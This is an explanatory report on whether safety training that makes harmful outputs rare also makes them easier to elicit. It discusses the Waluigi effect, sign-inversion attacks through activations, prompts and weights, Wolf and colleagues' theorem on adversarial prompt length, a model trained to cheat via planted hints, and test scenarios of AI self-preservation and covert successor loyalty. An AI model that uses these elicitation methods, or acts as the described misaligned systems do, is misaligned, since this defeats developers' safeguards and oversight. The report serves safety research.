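# Does making bad outputs rare also make them easier to elicit deliberately?

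## Rare, hidden and removed: what the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it, a word at a time. Developers first train such a model on an enormous body of writing. They then train it further, so that it answers questions helpfully and declines, for instance, to explain how to make a nerve agent. Nobody doubts that the further training makes unwanted answers rare. The disagreement concerns what the rarity amounts to. Some researchers hold that a behaviour the model almost never shows is, for practical purposes, gone. Others hold that the ability stays where it was, under a habit of refusing. A few go further and argue that the training helps a determined adversary, since a model that reliably avoids something must distinguish it from everything else, and an adversary can exploit the distinction. (An adversary, in this literature, is anyone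 who sets out to bring back behaviour that the developer trained against. A hired tester counts as much as a criminal.)

Part of the disagreement arises because "gone", "hidden" and "easy" each have several meanings, and writers often cite a result that supports one meaning as if it supported another. Distinguishing these meanings requires a rough idea of how a model turns numbers into text.

### From probabilities to text

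Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, define a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Their example is the opening "So long and thanks for". The model in their figure gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. To write, a program picks one of these words at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the pick was "all", the next round puts .77 on "the". (Strictly the unit is a token, which is a word or a piece of one, but "word" will do.)

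A model's next prediction depends on all the text so far: the user's question, the words the model has already produced, and usually a system prompt, which is an instruction that the developer or operator places before the conversation without showing it to the user. Its answer is a probable continuation of that text. The probability that a model behaves badly therefore depends on the context, and the most obvious way for an adversary to raise it is to change the context.

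Inside the model, a neural network computes a score *z* for every word in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*(word *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

*Sparse Text Generation* (2020) points out that the softmax gives every word in the vocabulary some probability, however small, because the exponential of any number is positive. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it is positive too. A twenty-word sentence in which each word has a one-in-a-thousand chance has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, which is above zero but so small that nobody will ever draw the sentence.

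Every model assigns some probability to every string, even a model with random weights that has never processed any text about chemistry. So a safety-trained model can still produce a harmful answer in the sense that the answer's probability isn't zero, but this doesn't distinguish it from any other model.

A zero probability of producing a string doesn't prove much either, because decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text, often discards unlikely words before picking one. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the general form, in which the decoder keeps a chosen set of words, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest. The set may be the *k* most likely words, or the smallest group whose probabilities add up to some share *p*. In the extreme case, the decoder keeps only the most likely word, which *Closing the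 Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) identifies as greedy decoding. A string that no user can obtain under such a rule may become obtainable when someone switches the rule off. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) treat reachability as a property of the model and the decoding rule together, since changing the rule can change which words are reachable without changing the model.

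### How training makes an answer rare

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It continues documents and has not been trained to act as an assistant. Developers then train it further in several stages, together called post-training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the usual order as instruction tuning, then training a reward model, then optimising the language model against that reward.

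Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, in this case requests paired with good responses. Each training step adjusts the network to make the good response more probable. Since the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, the combined probability of the others falls by the same amount. Bad responses therefore become rare even though they never appear in the training data.

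Reinforcement learning from human feedback works on the model's own answers. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the steps. People give preference labels or other feedback on answers; the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements; and then the developer repeatedly adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In a common version, a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. That version has an exact ideal solution, which actual training only approximates:

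π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*, *r* is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. If two answers start equally likely, β is 1 and their rewards differ by ten points, the worse answer ends up about 22,000 times less likely than the better one. But the formula only reweights what the starting model already contained, so no finite reward, however low, takes a nonzero probability to zero.

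When harmful outputs become rarer, the probability they lose goes mostly to refusals, which are oddly uniform. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that a model's responses to harmful instructions overlap with one another far more than its responses to normal ones. The refusals vary little with the content of the request beyond a coarse signal that it is harmful. Refusing therefore seems to be a special case added to the model's repertoire. This is consistent with the view that the older abilities remain intact, but does not establish it.

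Suppression here means training that lowers the probability of a behaviour without showing that the model has lost the ability to produce it. A model's tail is the set of outputs to which it gives very low probability for a given prompt. In a small experiment in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), researchers trained a model against toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to score outputs, and trained a second sampler alongside it to find outputs that still scored badly. Near the end of training, the model's typical outputs were bland descriptions of a person, but the second sampler was still finding ruder ones in the tail, which anyone judging the model by its ordinary samples would have missed.

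### Removal is a comparison

If neither a positive probability nor a low one shows whether a behaviour has been removed, another test is needed. Research on unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or a particular ability, offers the test of comparing the model with one that never learned it.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call retraining from scratch without the unwanted data the field's "gold standard". The quotation marks are deliberate, because even a model that never saw the data may produce it. If a developer deletes someone's telephone number from the training data and trains a new model, that model still learns what telephone numbers look like and may produce that very number. The most we can reasonably ask of removal, then, is that the behaviour be no easier to elicit than it would be from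 a comparable model that never learned it.

The definition is strict and expensive to test, since retraining today's largest models is often prohibitively costly, as Bogen and colleagues note. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, says that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee even in principle, and presents suppression as the more practical aim. Researchers who want a true comparison therefore work with smaller models, either training them on filtered data or deliberately training a bad behavior into a model, so that they have copies from before and after.

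He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, took the second route, and their figures show how much the result depends on the choice of comparison. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint that pointed to a wrong option. They measured the share of questions that the model answered correctly without the hint but answered with the hinted option when the hint was present.

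| Version of GPT-OSS-20B | Follows the planted hint |
|---|---|
| As released, before any cheating lessons | 26.1% |
| After training to cheat | 70.3% |
| After fine-tuning on honest answers | 5.9% |
| After the researchers' own suppression method | 2.0% |

The released model, which had not been taught to cheat, still followed the hint about a quarter of the time. If an attack raised the best suppressed version's rate from 2.0% to 26%, that would be a thirteenfold increase, but it would only bring the model back to about the released model's rate, so by that comparison the attack would have recovered nothing. Nor does the 2.0% rate show that the cheating is gone, even though it is well below the released model's rate, because it was measured when nobody was trying to elicit the cheating.

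### Three claims and the baseline each one needs

Elicitation effort is the least an adversary must do to get a behaviour from a model, for a given kind of access and a stated rate of success. C(after) is this effort for the suppressed model, C(before) is the effort for the same model before suppression, and C(never) is the effort for a comparable model that never learned the behaviour. These quantities help distinguish three claims that are often made together.

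| Claim | What it asserts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The behaviour is still in the model: C(after) is less than C(never) | A comparable model that never learned it |
| Cheap recovery | An adversary with the stated access can bring it back at low cost: C(after) is small | The same suppressed model, asked plainly |
| Easier than before | Suppression lowered the price: C(after) is less than C(before) | The same model before suppression |

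To say that a behaviour has been removed is to deny the persistence claim. The claim that an adversary can easily get the behaviour back has to be tested against a plain request, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the adversary's effort made a difference. If a model gives the answer one time in five to anyone who asks, an attack that succeeds one time in four has achieved very little. The word "back" also assumes persistence. If a model that never had the behaviour can acquire it just as quickly, the adversary has taught the model something new.

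None of these claims implies the next. A behaviour may persist but take weeks of work to revive. It may be easy to revive but still harder to elicit than it was originally. This is usually the case when an attack on a safety-trained model succeeds, because the attacker needs a trick where a plain question would have worked before. A report that a trick raises the success rate from 1% to 90% is evidence that the behaviour is easy to revive. It doesn't show whether suppression made the behaviour easier to elicit, because nobody tested the model before suppression.

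The claim that suppression makes bad behaviour easier to elicit than before is very demanding, because the behaviour may already have been easy to elicit. The cheating model of He and colleagues followed the hint on 70.3% of the questions that counted, so an adversary who wanted one instance needed fewer than two such questions on average. No training could reduce that number much further. Suppression can make a behaviour easier to elicit only where the earlier model showed it rarely, clumsily, or in an unpredictable mixture with good behaviour. The adversary's goal may also matter. Suppression could in principle make it harder to get a single bad answer but easier to get bad answers on command, ninety-nine times in a hundred, or the reverse.

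Comparing a model before and after post-training can also mislead, because post-training does at least two things at once. It teaches the model to follow instructions and to avoid certain behaviour. Jurafsky and Martin note that instruction-tuned models are very good at doing what a prompt asks. A base model has not had that training, so if a one-line command elicits bad behaviour more reliably from the finished assistant than from the base model, instruction tuning alone may explain the difference. A fair comparison uses two models with the same instruction tuning, only one of which has also been trained to avoid the behaviour.

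### What the adversary holds and what the adversary pays

Depending on the attack, researchers measure how hard an output is to elicit by the number of samples drawn, the length of the prompt, the steps of an automated search, the number of training examples or the hours of work. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counts forward and backward passes through the network, which puts attacks of different design on one scale of computation. But there is no general way to convert between samples and training examples, so comparisons are most reliable between attacks that use the same kind of access to the model.

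An adversary with the least access can only write prompts and read replies, as an ordinary user does. Developers who pay to use a model through a programming interface can often write the system prompt as well. Some can also control the sampling, by changing settings such as temperature or by asking again many times. Some services, and every model that runs on the adversary's own machine, allow prefilling, in which the adversary writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. An adversary with a copy of the model can also alter its activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to a prediction, and can change its weights, the stored numbers that training produced, by training it further. Changing the weights does not always require a copy, because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service.

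Che and colleagues mainly distinguish attacks on the input from what they call model tampering, which covers attacks on activations and weights. They want testers to use both because no one can search every prompt, since there are vastly more strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe. The model may therefore be capable of worse behaviour than testers find. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the effort needed to elicit a behaviour, but a failed attack gives no lower bound, since a better one may be found later. This is a problem for all three claims, especially the easier-than-before claim, which compares two amounts of effort that nobody can measure exactly. The comparison is meaningful only if researchers search equally hard on both models, and in practice they have much more reason to search hard on the suppressed one.

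Ordinary testing has another limit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two models may give identical outputs on every test but compute them in quite different ways internally. For example, one model may have lost a behaviour while the other may be withholding it under the test conditions, and both would score equally well.

### A worked example: GPT-5.2 under two instructions

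A result in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, early 2026) illustrates these distinctions. The paper tested whether stories and articles about badly behaved AI make models behave worse, using 4,174 short scenarios written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Each scenario puts an AI system in a delicate position and offers two courses of action, one acceptable and one misaligned. The misaligned action might, for example, serve the system's own power or survival at the expense of what its developers and users want. In one scenario, the system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, covertly, to the current system's values.

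To check the test, the researchers gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 under two system prompts. The first described a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and the model chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time. The second told the model to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose, and it picked that option 99% of the time. The researchers concluded that their questions measure obvious forms of misalignment, which was all the check was meant to establish. In several of the cases where the model chose an option labelled misaligned under the first prompt, that option was arguably just as good.

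Because there are only two options, a model that could not tell them apart would score around 50% under either instruction. To avoid the misaligned option 99 times in 100, GPT-5.2 had to identify it about that often. Its very low score under the first instruction therefore depended on still being able to recognise misaligned behaviour. The second instruction used the same ability but reversed the choice.

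The 99% figure measures whether GPT-5.2 knows what a misaligned AI would do, not whether it is disposed to act that way. A driving examiner can similarly describe what a reckless driver would do at a junction without being a dangerous driver. The figure below 1% is the better guide to GPT-5.2's disposition, at least for short multiple-choice questions under a prompt that asks for good conduct.

The result has limited bearing on the three claims. One instruction was enough to recover the output, with access only to prompts, but that output was just a label saying which of two actions was the bad one. Safety training does not generally forbid a model to give such a label, so the result does not show that a suppressed behaviour returned. Picking an option is also very different from carrying out a plan.

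The evidence on persistence lacks a comparison with a model that never learned about misaligned AI, and the wording of the test makes this omission more serious. The second instruction spelled out what a misaligned AI cares about, including self-preservation, power and deception. A capable reader new to the idea could have used that description to sort most of the options. Bogen and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in unlearning, where a prompt can put back the information that the developer removed.

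The claim that safety training made bad outputs easier to elicit than before is also unsupported. The training may have made GPT-5.2 more reliable at picking out misaligned choices, or the model might have scored 99% without it. To find out, someone would have to give both instructions to a version with the same training in following instructions but no safety training, and OpenAI has not released one.

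## The case that suppression makes bad behaviour easier to call up

Some writers think developers should expect reversals like the one that Tice and colleagues produced in GPT-5.2. They argue that training a model to avoid bad behaviour also sharpens its representation of that behaviour. The argument began in 2023 as an analogy with fiction, but the claim that suppression makes bad behaviour easier to elicit than before now rests mostly on a later theorem and a few measurements.

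### The Waluigi effect

Cleo Nardo gave the idea its popular name, the Waluigi effect. In Nintendo's video games, Waluigi is the scheming counterpart of the good-natured Luigi. Nardo claims that once developers have trained a language model to have a desirable property, users can more easily elicit the exact opposite. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) defines the effect in much the same way and adds that people often produce it through prompt steering or role-play.

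Nardo pictures a model as a blend of characters, any of whom might be speaking the next line. Each new line of text makes some of them more plausible and others less. Suppose a developer describes a chatbot that detests croissants. The description makes sincere croissant-haters, whom Nardo calls luigis, more plausible. It does the same for waluigis, who love croissants but have a reason to hide it, because they would talk the same way until they stopped pretending.

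Nardo's reasons for expecting such pretenders come from the text on which models train. Stories pair heroes with villains, and the villain is often the hero with the traits reversed. Anyone who has met the kindly dog-lovers at the start of *101 Dalmatians* can half predict Cruella de Vil. Rules, too, imply breaches: a forum that forbids a subject probably has members who keep raising it, so a model that reads the prohibition has grounds to expect the forbidden talk. The remaining reason is about the cost of a description. It takes a great deal to specify what politeness is, but once a model has the concept, reversing it takes almost nothing. Nardo puts this as a formula:

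*K*(waluigi | luigi) ≪ *K*(waluigi)

*K* is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The left side is the length of the extra program needed to produce the bad character given the good one, and the right side is the length of the program needed to produce the bad character from nothing. In this picture, the developer supplies the long description of the good character, and the adversary only reverses it.

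*K* doesn't depend on the language model. The shortest program for a character has the same length before and after training, so the inequality can't by itself show that training changed the adversary's position. Nardo saw that *K* was not quite the right quantity and proposed another that does depend on the model, *S*(*X*) = −log₂ *P*(*X*), where *P*(*X*) is the probability of character *X* under the model. If the scheming assistant has a probability of one in a million in a base model, summoning it takes about 20 bits. If the probability is one in four once the polite assistant is in place, summoning it takes 2 bits.

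Even so, the formula leaves out an item on the adversary's bill. A trained model resists, and the adversary has to get past the training before reversing anything. One otherwise sympathetic critic made the point by itemising the costs. Call the cost of getting past the training *J*. Suppression makes the bad character easier to reach than before only if

*J* + *S*(waluigi | luigi) < *S*(waluigi)

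With the numbers above, *J* would have to stay below 18 bits. Nothing in Nardo's argument limits *J*, and safety training is meant to raise it.

The same critic noticed that the effect should vanish for simple traits. A base model has already learned what "unkind" means, and a user can ask it for an unkind character in one word. Training has no hidden opposite to uncover, so *S*(waluigi) was already small and *J* only adds difficulty. The argument is stronger for an elaborate persona that a company has spent months building, because the base model had nothing comparable ready. Even then, it's often unclear what the opposite would be. The reverse of a Christian preacher might be a satanist, an atheist or a bored teenager. The problem is even clearer for dangerous knowledge, because the opposite of refusing to answer is answering, which doesn't require an inverted character.

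Nardo also conjectured that long conversations tend to end with the model acting as the waluigi, because a waluigi can imitate a luigi indefinitely, whereas one openly villainous line rules the luigi out. A reader replied that good behaviour is still evidence of good character, even if weak evidence, and gave a small calculation. Suppose Luigi always produces the letter A, Waluigi produces A or B with equal chance, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, so after ten of them Waluigi's probability is 1 in 1,025. Even over an endless conversation, the chance of ever seeing a B is only 50%, the same as Waluigi's starting probability.

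Another reader partly defended the conjecture by pointing out that models have limited memory. If the model can take only the last ten letters into account, Waluigi's probability never drops below 1 in 1,025. Each step then has about a 1 in 2,050 chance of producing a B, so one eventually appears. If Waluigi sticks to B after that, the conversation never recovers. Nardo accepted that the shift to Waluigi was not inevitable. In any case, the conjecture is about drift without an adversary, and it doesn't compare models before and after training.

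### A committee with an opposed member

Lee and colleagues turned the Waluigi effect into a theorem. They treat a model as a committee whose members are themselves probability distributions *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ with weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ that sum to one. The committee multiplies its members' opinions together:

*P*(*o*) ∝ *P*₁(*o*)^*w*₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^*w*ₙ

One member is Luigi, a benevolent persona. The theorem covers the case where Luigi's weight rises by δ while the model's log-probabilities may change by no more than ε overall. When δ is large compared with ε, this change alone would exceed the limit, so other weight changes must offset part of it. Giving more weight to Waluigi, a member that shifts the log-probabilities in the opposite direction, would do this. The paper gives a minimum for the increase in Waluigi's weight.

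Reducing the weight of a member that leans the same way as Luigi would cancel the push equally well, and the general inequality allows for this. To ensure that Waluigi's weight rises, the paper adds the condition that no friendly or neutral member loses weight. Taken strictly, that condition can't hold, because the weights must sum to one. If Luigi gains weight and no friendly or neutral member loses any, Waluigi's weight must fall. The result survives if neutral members can lose weight, but it then applies only to a fairly specific kind of committee.

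It also describes a model that hardly changes. The limit ε keeps the new behaviour close to the old, so the chance of a bad output stays about the same, whatever happens to the weights behind it. Training that makes a common behaviour rare, however, changes the chance of that behaviour a lot. Lee and colleagues call their analysis a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have found such personas in any particular model. They also prove that, for the same small amount of change, deliberately bringing out the opposed persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more, to a first approximation, than strengthening the good persona alone.

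### The alignment paradox

In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) make a similar case that doesn't involve characters, concluding that "more virtuous AI may be more easily made vicious." Their premises are that a model can't learn what is good without learning what is bad, and that developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad behaviour. Training, they argue, therefore sharpens the model's distinction between good and bad and separates it from everything else the model has learned. An adversary can then reverse the distinction without affecting the model's fluency or knowledge. They call this a "sign-inversion" attack.

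West and Aydin describe three places where an adversary might make the reversal. One is the network's internal states, which an adversary with a copy of the weights can alter. In their example, a model might answer a question about Vladimir Putin favourably, neutrally or critically. The internal state before a favourable answer differs from the state before a neutral one by roughly the same vector whatever the question, and adding that vector pushes the model towards a favourable answer. They illustrate the paradox with a drawing in which a strongly aligned model has two separate clusters of states and a weakly aligned one has two that overlap. The drawing includes no experimental results, and experiments on real networks are needed to show whether training really separates the clusters.

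An adversary without access to the weights can still manipulate the prompt. West and Aydin cite *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), which proved, under certain assumptions, that a long enough prompt can amplify any remaining trace of bad behaviour. In West and Aydin's view, developers therefore face a "catch-22": they seem to have reason to eliminate the trace, but each step towards doing so also sharpens the model's distinction between good and bad, which makes the prompts more effective.

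The third place an adversary can intervene is the output, by letting the aligned model answer as usual and having a second model rewrite the answer to suit other values. An aligned model is good at correcting slanted text, and the second model can learn what to undo from examples of those corrections. This may be a hazard for a company whose service a hostile government wants to repackage. But it is weak evidence that suppression makes bad behaviour easier to elicit, because the second model produces the slant. The aligned model never misbehaves, and getting it to do so is no easier than before.

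*The AI Alignment Paradox*, a 2025 opinion column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, calls for other researchers to formalise and test its idea. The assumption that most needs testing is that training a model to use the distinction between good and bad also sharpens that distinction. A model that has read most of the internet may distinguish good from bad about as well as it ever will before safety training begins. Safety training could then teach the model to refuse what it already recognises as bad without sharpening the distinction, and an adversary would gain nothing from it.

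### A model as a mixture

Wolf and colleagues supply the mathematics that the other versions lack. They write the model's probability for a text *s* as a weighted sum of a badly behaved component and a well behaved one:

*P*(*s*) = α *P*₋(*s*) + (1 − α) *P*₊(*s*)

A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The bad component's average score is at most a negative number γ for any prompt. The weight α is the bad component's share before any prompt, and it is tiny in a well-suppressed model. The formula applies to the whole text, including the prompt, so the components' shares when the model replies depend on what the adversary has written.

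A second number, β, measures how different the two components are. Each sentence that the bad component produces has one probability under that component and another under the good one. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over such sentences, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats. Wolf and colleagues assume that this divergence exceeds β for each new sentence, however long the text already is. If β is 4, a typical sentence from the bad component is about 55 times as probable under that component as under the good one (*e*⁴ ≈ 55).

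Bayes' rule then gives the bad component's share *w* after a prompt *s*:

*w* / (1 − *w*) = [α / (1 − α)] × [*P*₋(*s*) / *P*₊(*s*)]

Take logarithms and split the prompt into its *n* sentences:

ln[*w* / (1 − *w*)] = ln[α / (1 − α)] + Σᵢ ln[*P*₋(*s*ᵢ | earlier text) / *P*₊(*s*ᵢ | earlier text)]

The first term on the right is the adversary's starting handicap, roughly −ln(1/α). If the adversary writes as the bad component would, each term of the sum averages more than β, so *n* sentences raise the log-odds by more than *n*β on average. At least one sequence of sentences must raise them by at least the average, so a long enough prompt exists that overcomes the handicap.

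Wolf and colleagues' Theorem 1 says how long it needs to be. For any tolerance ε, there is a prompt of

*n* = (1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, which is to say within ε of the bad component's worst guaranteed conduct. The term ln 1/α pays off the handicap, and the other two buy a margin of safety for the adversary. Because α enters through its logarithm, rarity is a cheap sort of protection to overcome. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences, which is 1.7 sentences when β is 4.

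The formula also shows how suppression could backfire. Training lowers α, which lengthens the prompt needed to elicit bad behaviour. But if training also raises β, by making the good component less like the bad one, the prompt gets shorter again. The values below are invented to show the size of the two effects, with ε set at 0.1.

| Illustrative case | ln 1/α | β | Sufficient prompt, in sentences |
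|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| After training, β unchanged | 24 | 4 | 6.9 |
| After training, β raised | 24 | 20 | 1.4 |

Here training has cut the bad component's share from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 26 billion. If nothing else changes, the prompt length sufficient to elicit the bad behaviour nearly triples. If β also rises fivefold, a shorter prompt is sufficient than before training. The length stays the same if β rises 2.9-fold, to about 11.4.

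Which model is easier to exploit also depends on the adversary's goal. Suppose each sentence adds β to the log-odds of the bad component. After one sentence, the bad component has a 12% share in the untrained model and under 2% in the trained model with the raised β. After two, the shares are 88% and almost 100%, because a large β makes the switch abrupt. An adversary who wants one bad reply and will ask ten times does better with the untrained model and a single sentence, while one who needs every reply to be bad does better with the trained model and two sentences.

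Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to common defences. A reassuring system prompt adds to the length that the adversary needs, roughly in proportion to its own length. Generating *m* replies and showing only the best-behaved adds ln(*m*)/β, so with β at 20, choosing the best of 100 replies costs the adversary about a quarter of a sentence. In a conversation the model's own good replies count as evidence for the good component, and the adversary has to write more to outweigh them. (This is the same force that the toy calculation with the letters A and B set against Nardo's drift.)

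The theorem holds for any α above zero, however small. Softmax gives every string a nonzero probability, so any model can be written as a mixture of this kind if α can be arbitrarily small, at least for texts up to a fixed length. This includes a model that never learned the behaviour, though the prompt needed to elicit it would be extremely long. The theorem therefore applies whether the behaviour was suppressed or removed, and distinguishing the two requires knowing the actual sizes of α and β.

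### What Wolf and colleagues measured

The researchers estimated those sizes using Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, and Llama 2 13B chat, the version Meta trained further as an assistant. They looked at two behaviours, agreeableness and hostility to immigration. Nobody knows how to extract a bad component from a real model, so they built a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy to make undesirable statements, and took their prompts from its output. The fine-tuning requires access to the weights, but the finished prompts are ordinary text.

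Their first measurement compared the bad stand-in with the chat model, which served as the good component. It gave a β of about 20 for agreeableness and roughly half that for hostility to immigration. A second measurement tracked how quickly the chat model's predictions came to resemble the stand-in's as the prompt grew. In theory, the divergence between them starts near ln(1/α) and falls by about β per sentence, reaching zero after ln(1/α)/β sentences. For agreeableness, the fitted line reached zero at three sentences, and the chat model's replies did turn bad at about that length. A default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

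The researchers then repeated the second measurement on the pretrained model and got a β of 1 to 2, which they describe as five times smaller than the chat model's. The chat model's β on this measurement was about 5 to 10; the figure of 20 came from a different procedure. The range of 5 to 10 agrees with their estimate that ln 1/α lies between 18 and 30 for the behaviours they studied, since dividing those values by three gives 6 to 10.

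| | Llama 2 13B, pretrained | Llama 2 13B chat |
|---|---|---|
| β, from the approach to the stand-in | 1 to 2 | about 5 to 10 |
| β, with the chat model as the good component | – | about 20 (agreeableness) |
| Replies after one sentence of prompt | some already bad | all good |
| Crossing point, ln(1/α)/β | no figure given | 3 sentences (agreeableness) |

A fivefold rise in β is well past the break-even point in the invented example. Whether it was enough for Llama depends on the pretrained model's α, which the paper plots but doesn't give as a number. If ln 1/α is 24 for the chat model, Theorem 1 guarantees the adversary a shorter prompt after training as long as the bad component made up less than about 16% of the pretrained model. That is plausible, which explains why the researchers took the possibility seriously. They write that reinforcement learning from human feedback "may also render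 these same undesired behaviors more easily accessible via adversarial prompts", but leave this as "an open conjecture". West and Aydin cite the paper as theoretical and empirical evidence for their dilemma, which is a stronger claim than the researchers make.

The replies themselves, however, suggest that training made a first bad reply harder to elicit. After one sentence, the pretrained model was already producing bad replies, while the chat model was producing only good ones. The pretrained model declined gradually, and most of its replies that weren't bad were merely irrelevant, so the chat model may still have produced bad replies more reliably once past its threshold. But that would be a narrower claim than the one usually drawn from the paper.

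Wolf and colleagues also suggest that a rising β might explain an earlier finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that some undesirable behaviours became more frequent with more training on human feedback. But those behaviours weren't suppressed, so the finding isn't direct evidence of how suppression affects the difficulty of eliciting a behaviour.

### How far the theorem carries the conjecture

Theorem 1 gives prompt lengths that are guaranteed to be enough, and Wolf and colleagues note that shorter prompts may be enough too. Comparing two of these lengths therefore doesn't show which model actually needs the longer prompt. A model that consists only of its bad component (α = 1) needs no prompt at all, but when ε is 0.1 the formula still gives 3.7/β sentences, or between 1.8 and 3.7 sentences at the pretrained model's β. A low β increases the guaranteed length even when no prompt is needed,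 so it makes the pretrained model look harder to misalign than it is.

It is also unclear what β measured. The stand-in for the bad component came from fine-tuning, which changes a model's style as well as the content it will produce. The researchers computed the divergences from eight-token continuations, and a chat model's replies tend to begin in characteristic ways. The model may give a low probability to any unusual opening, even a harmless one. A large β could then reflect a narrow style more than a sharp distinction between good and bad behaviour. Repeating the measurement with a stand-in trained on harmless text in an unfamiliar style would help to separate the two.

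The mixture assumption fits only some of Wolf and colleagues' results. They used two prompt formats. With one, the chat model began to misbehave after about three sentences. With the other, plainer format, it kept answering well, which is why they could use it as the good component in their first measurement. Yet a β of 20 means that two sentences in that format should add about 40 nats to the log-odds, more than enough to overcome a handicap of 18 to 30. Either the chat model did not contain that stand-in at anything like the estimated weight, or it did not update as Bayes' rule requires. The pretrained model was tested only with the plainer format and began to misbehave after one sentence. On the one format used with both models, the suppressed model was clearly harder to push into bad behaviour.

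Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested the Bayesian picture more directly in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They studied how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, and fitted a curve that uses the same quantities as Wolf and colleagues' mixture: a prior weight on each task, and the probability of the examples under each task. They added a coefficient that lets an example count for more or less than one ideal Bayesian update, since real models read word by word and some examples are more informative than others.

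For small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian curve fitted about as well as three curves with no Bayesian reasoning behind them, with an average error of 0.0279 against 0.0268 to 0.0274. It was better at forecasting. When fitted to the first 5% of the points, it predicted the rest with an error of 0.0493, against 0.0621 for the next best curve. All four curves fitted worse after the researchers suppressed some of the tasks, with errors near 0.07 after fine-tuning and near 0.085 after training on preferences between answers. Real models may therefore behave enough like ideal mixtures for rough forecasts, but a good fit doesn't show that they are mixtures, and the fit is poorest for suppressed models, which are the models this report is about.

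Arora and colleagues also used harmful examples in the prompt to compare the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a later Meta model. They concluded that alignment "merely reduces the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not its learnability". In Wolf and colleagues' terms, α fell but β did not. Strictly, this rules out only a drop in β, but "merely" suggests that β stayed roughly the same. This matches the second row of the invented example, where the adversary needs more sentences after suppression. The conclusion is still uncomfortable for developers, because the behaviour persists and enough examples bring it back, but it doesn't support the idea that training made the examples work faster.

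Some of what the Waluigi effect was meant to explain has a simpler explanation. Much of the early excitement about the effect came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 told a *New York Times* reporter, after long and insistent prompting, that it wanted to destroy whatever it liked. Critics of Nardo replied that Bing might simply have had poor fine-tuning, and that ChatGPT, which had more of it, seemed to have become harder to subvert. They also noted that more capable models follow stranger requests. A model that understands role-play, irony and long instructions will respond to attacks that its predecessor would not have understood, even if nobody trained it to avoid anything. Instruction tuning alone might also explain the fivefold rise in β between Llama 2 13B and its chat version.

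## The case that suppression leaves bad behaviour no easier, or harder, to reach

Many researchers accept that bad behaviour survives safety training but see no reason to think that the training helps an adversary. Some think an adversary can undo the training with little effort, but that this only exposes behaviour that was there before. Others think that good training makes the behaviour much harder to elicit. A developer who holds the first view would expect much less protection from the training than one who holds the second.

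### What reward training does to the odds

The thin-cover view draws on the mathematics of reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model. For a prompt *x*, the developer looks for the model π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the answers *y* that π produces. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from the starting model π₀, multiplied by λ, which sets how strongly moving away is penalised. The solution is the same reweighting of the starting model's answers as before, π\* = π₀ · exp(*r*/λ) / *Z*(*x*), with λ in place of β. This follows because the quantity to be maximised equals λ ln *Z*(*x*) − λ · KL(π ‖ π\*). *Z*(*x*) does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice of π is π\*.

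Now compare a bad answer with a good one whose reward is higher by *D*. Dividing one probability by the other removes *Z*(*x*):

odds of the bad answer after training = odds before × exp(−*D*/λ)

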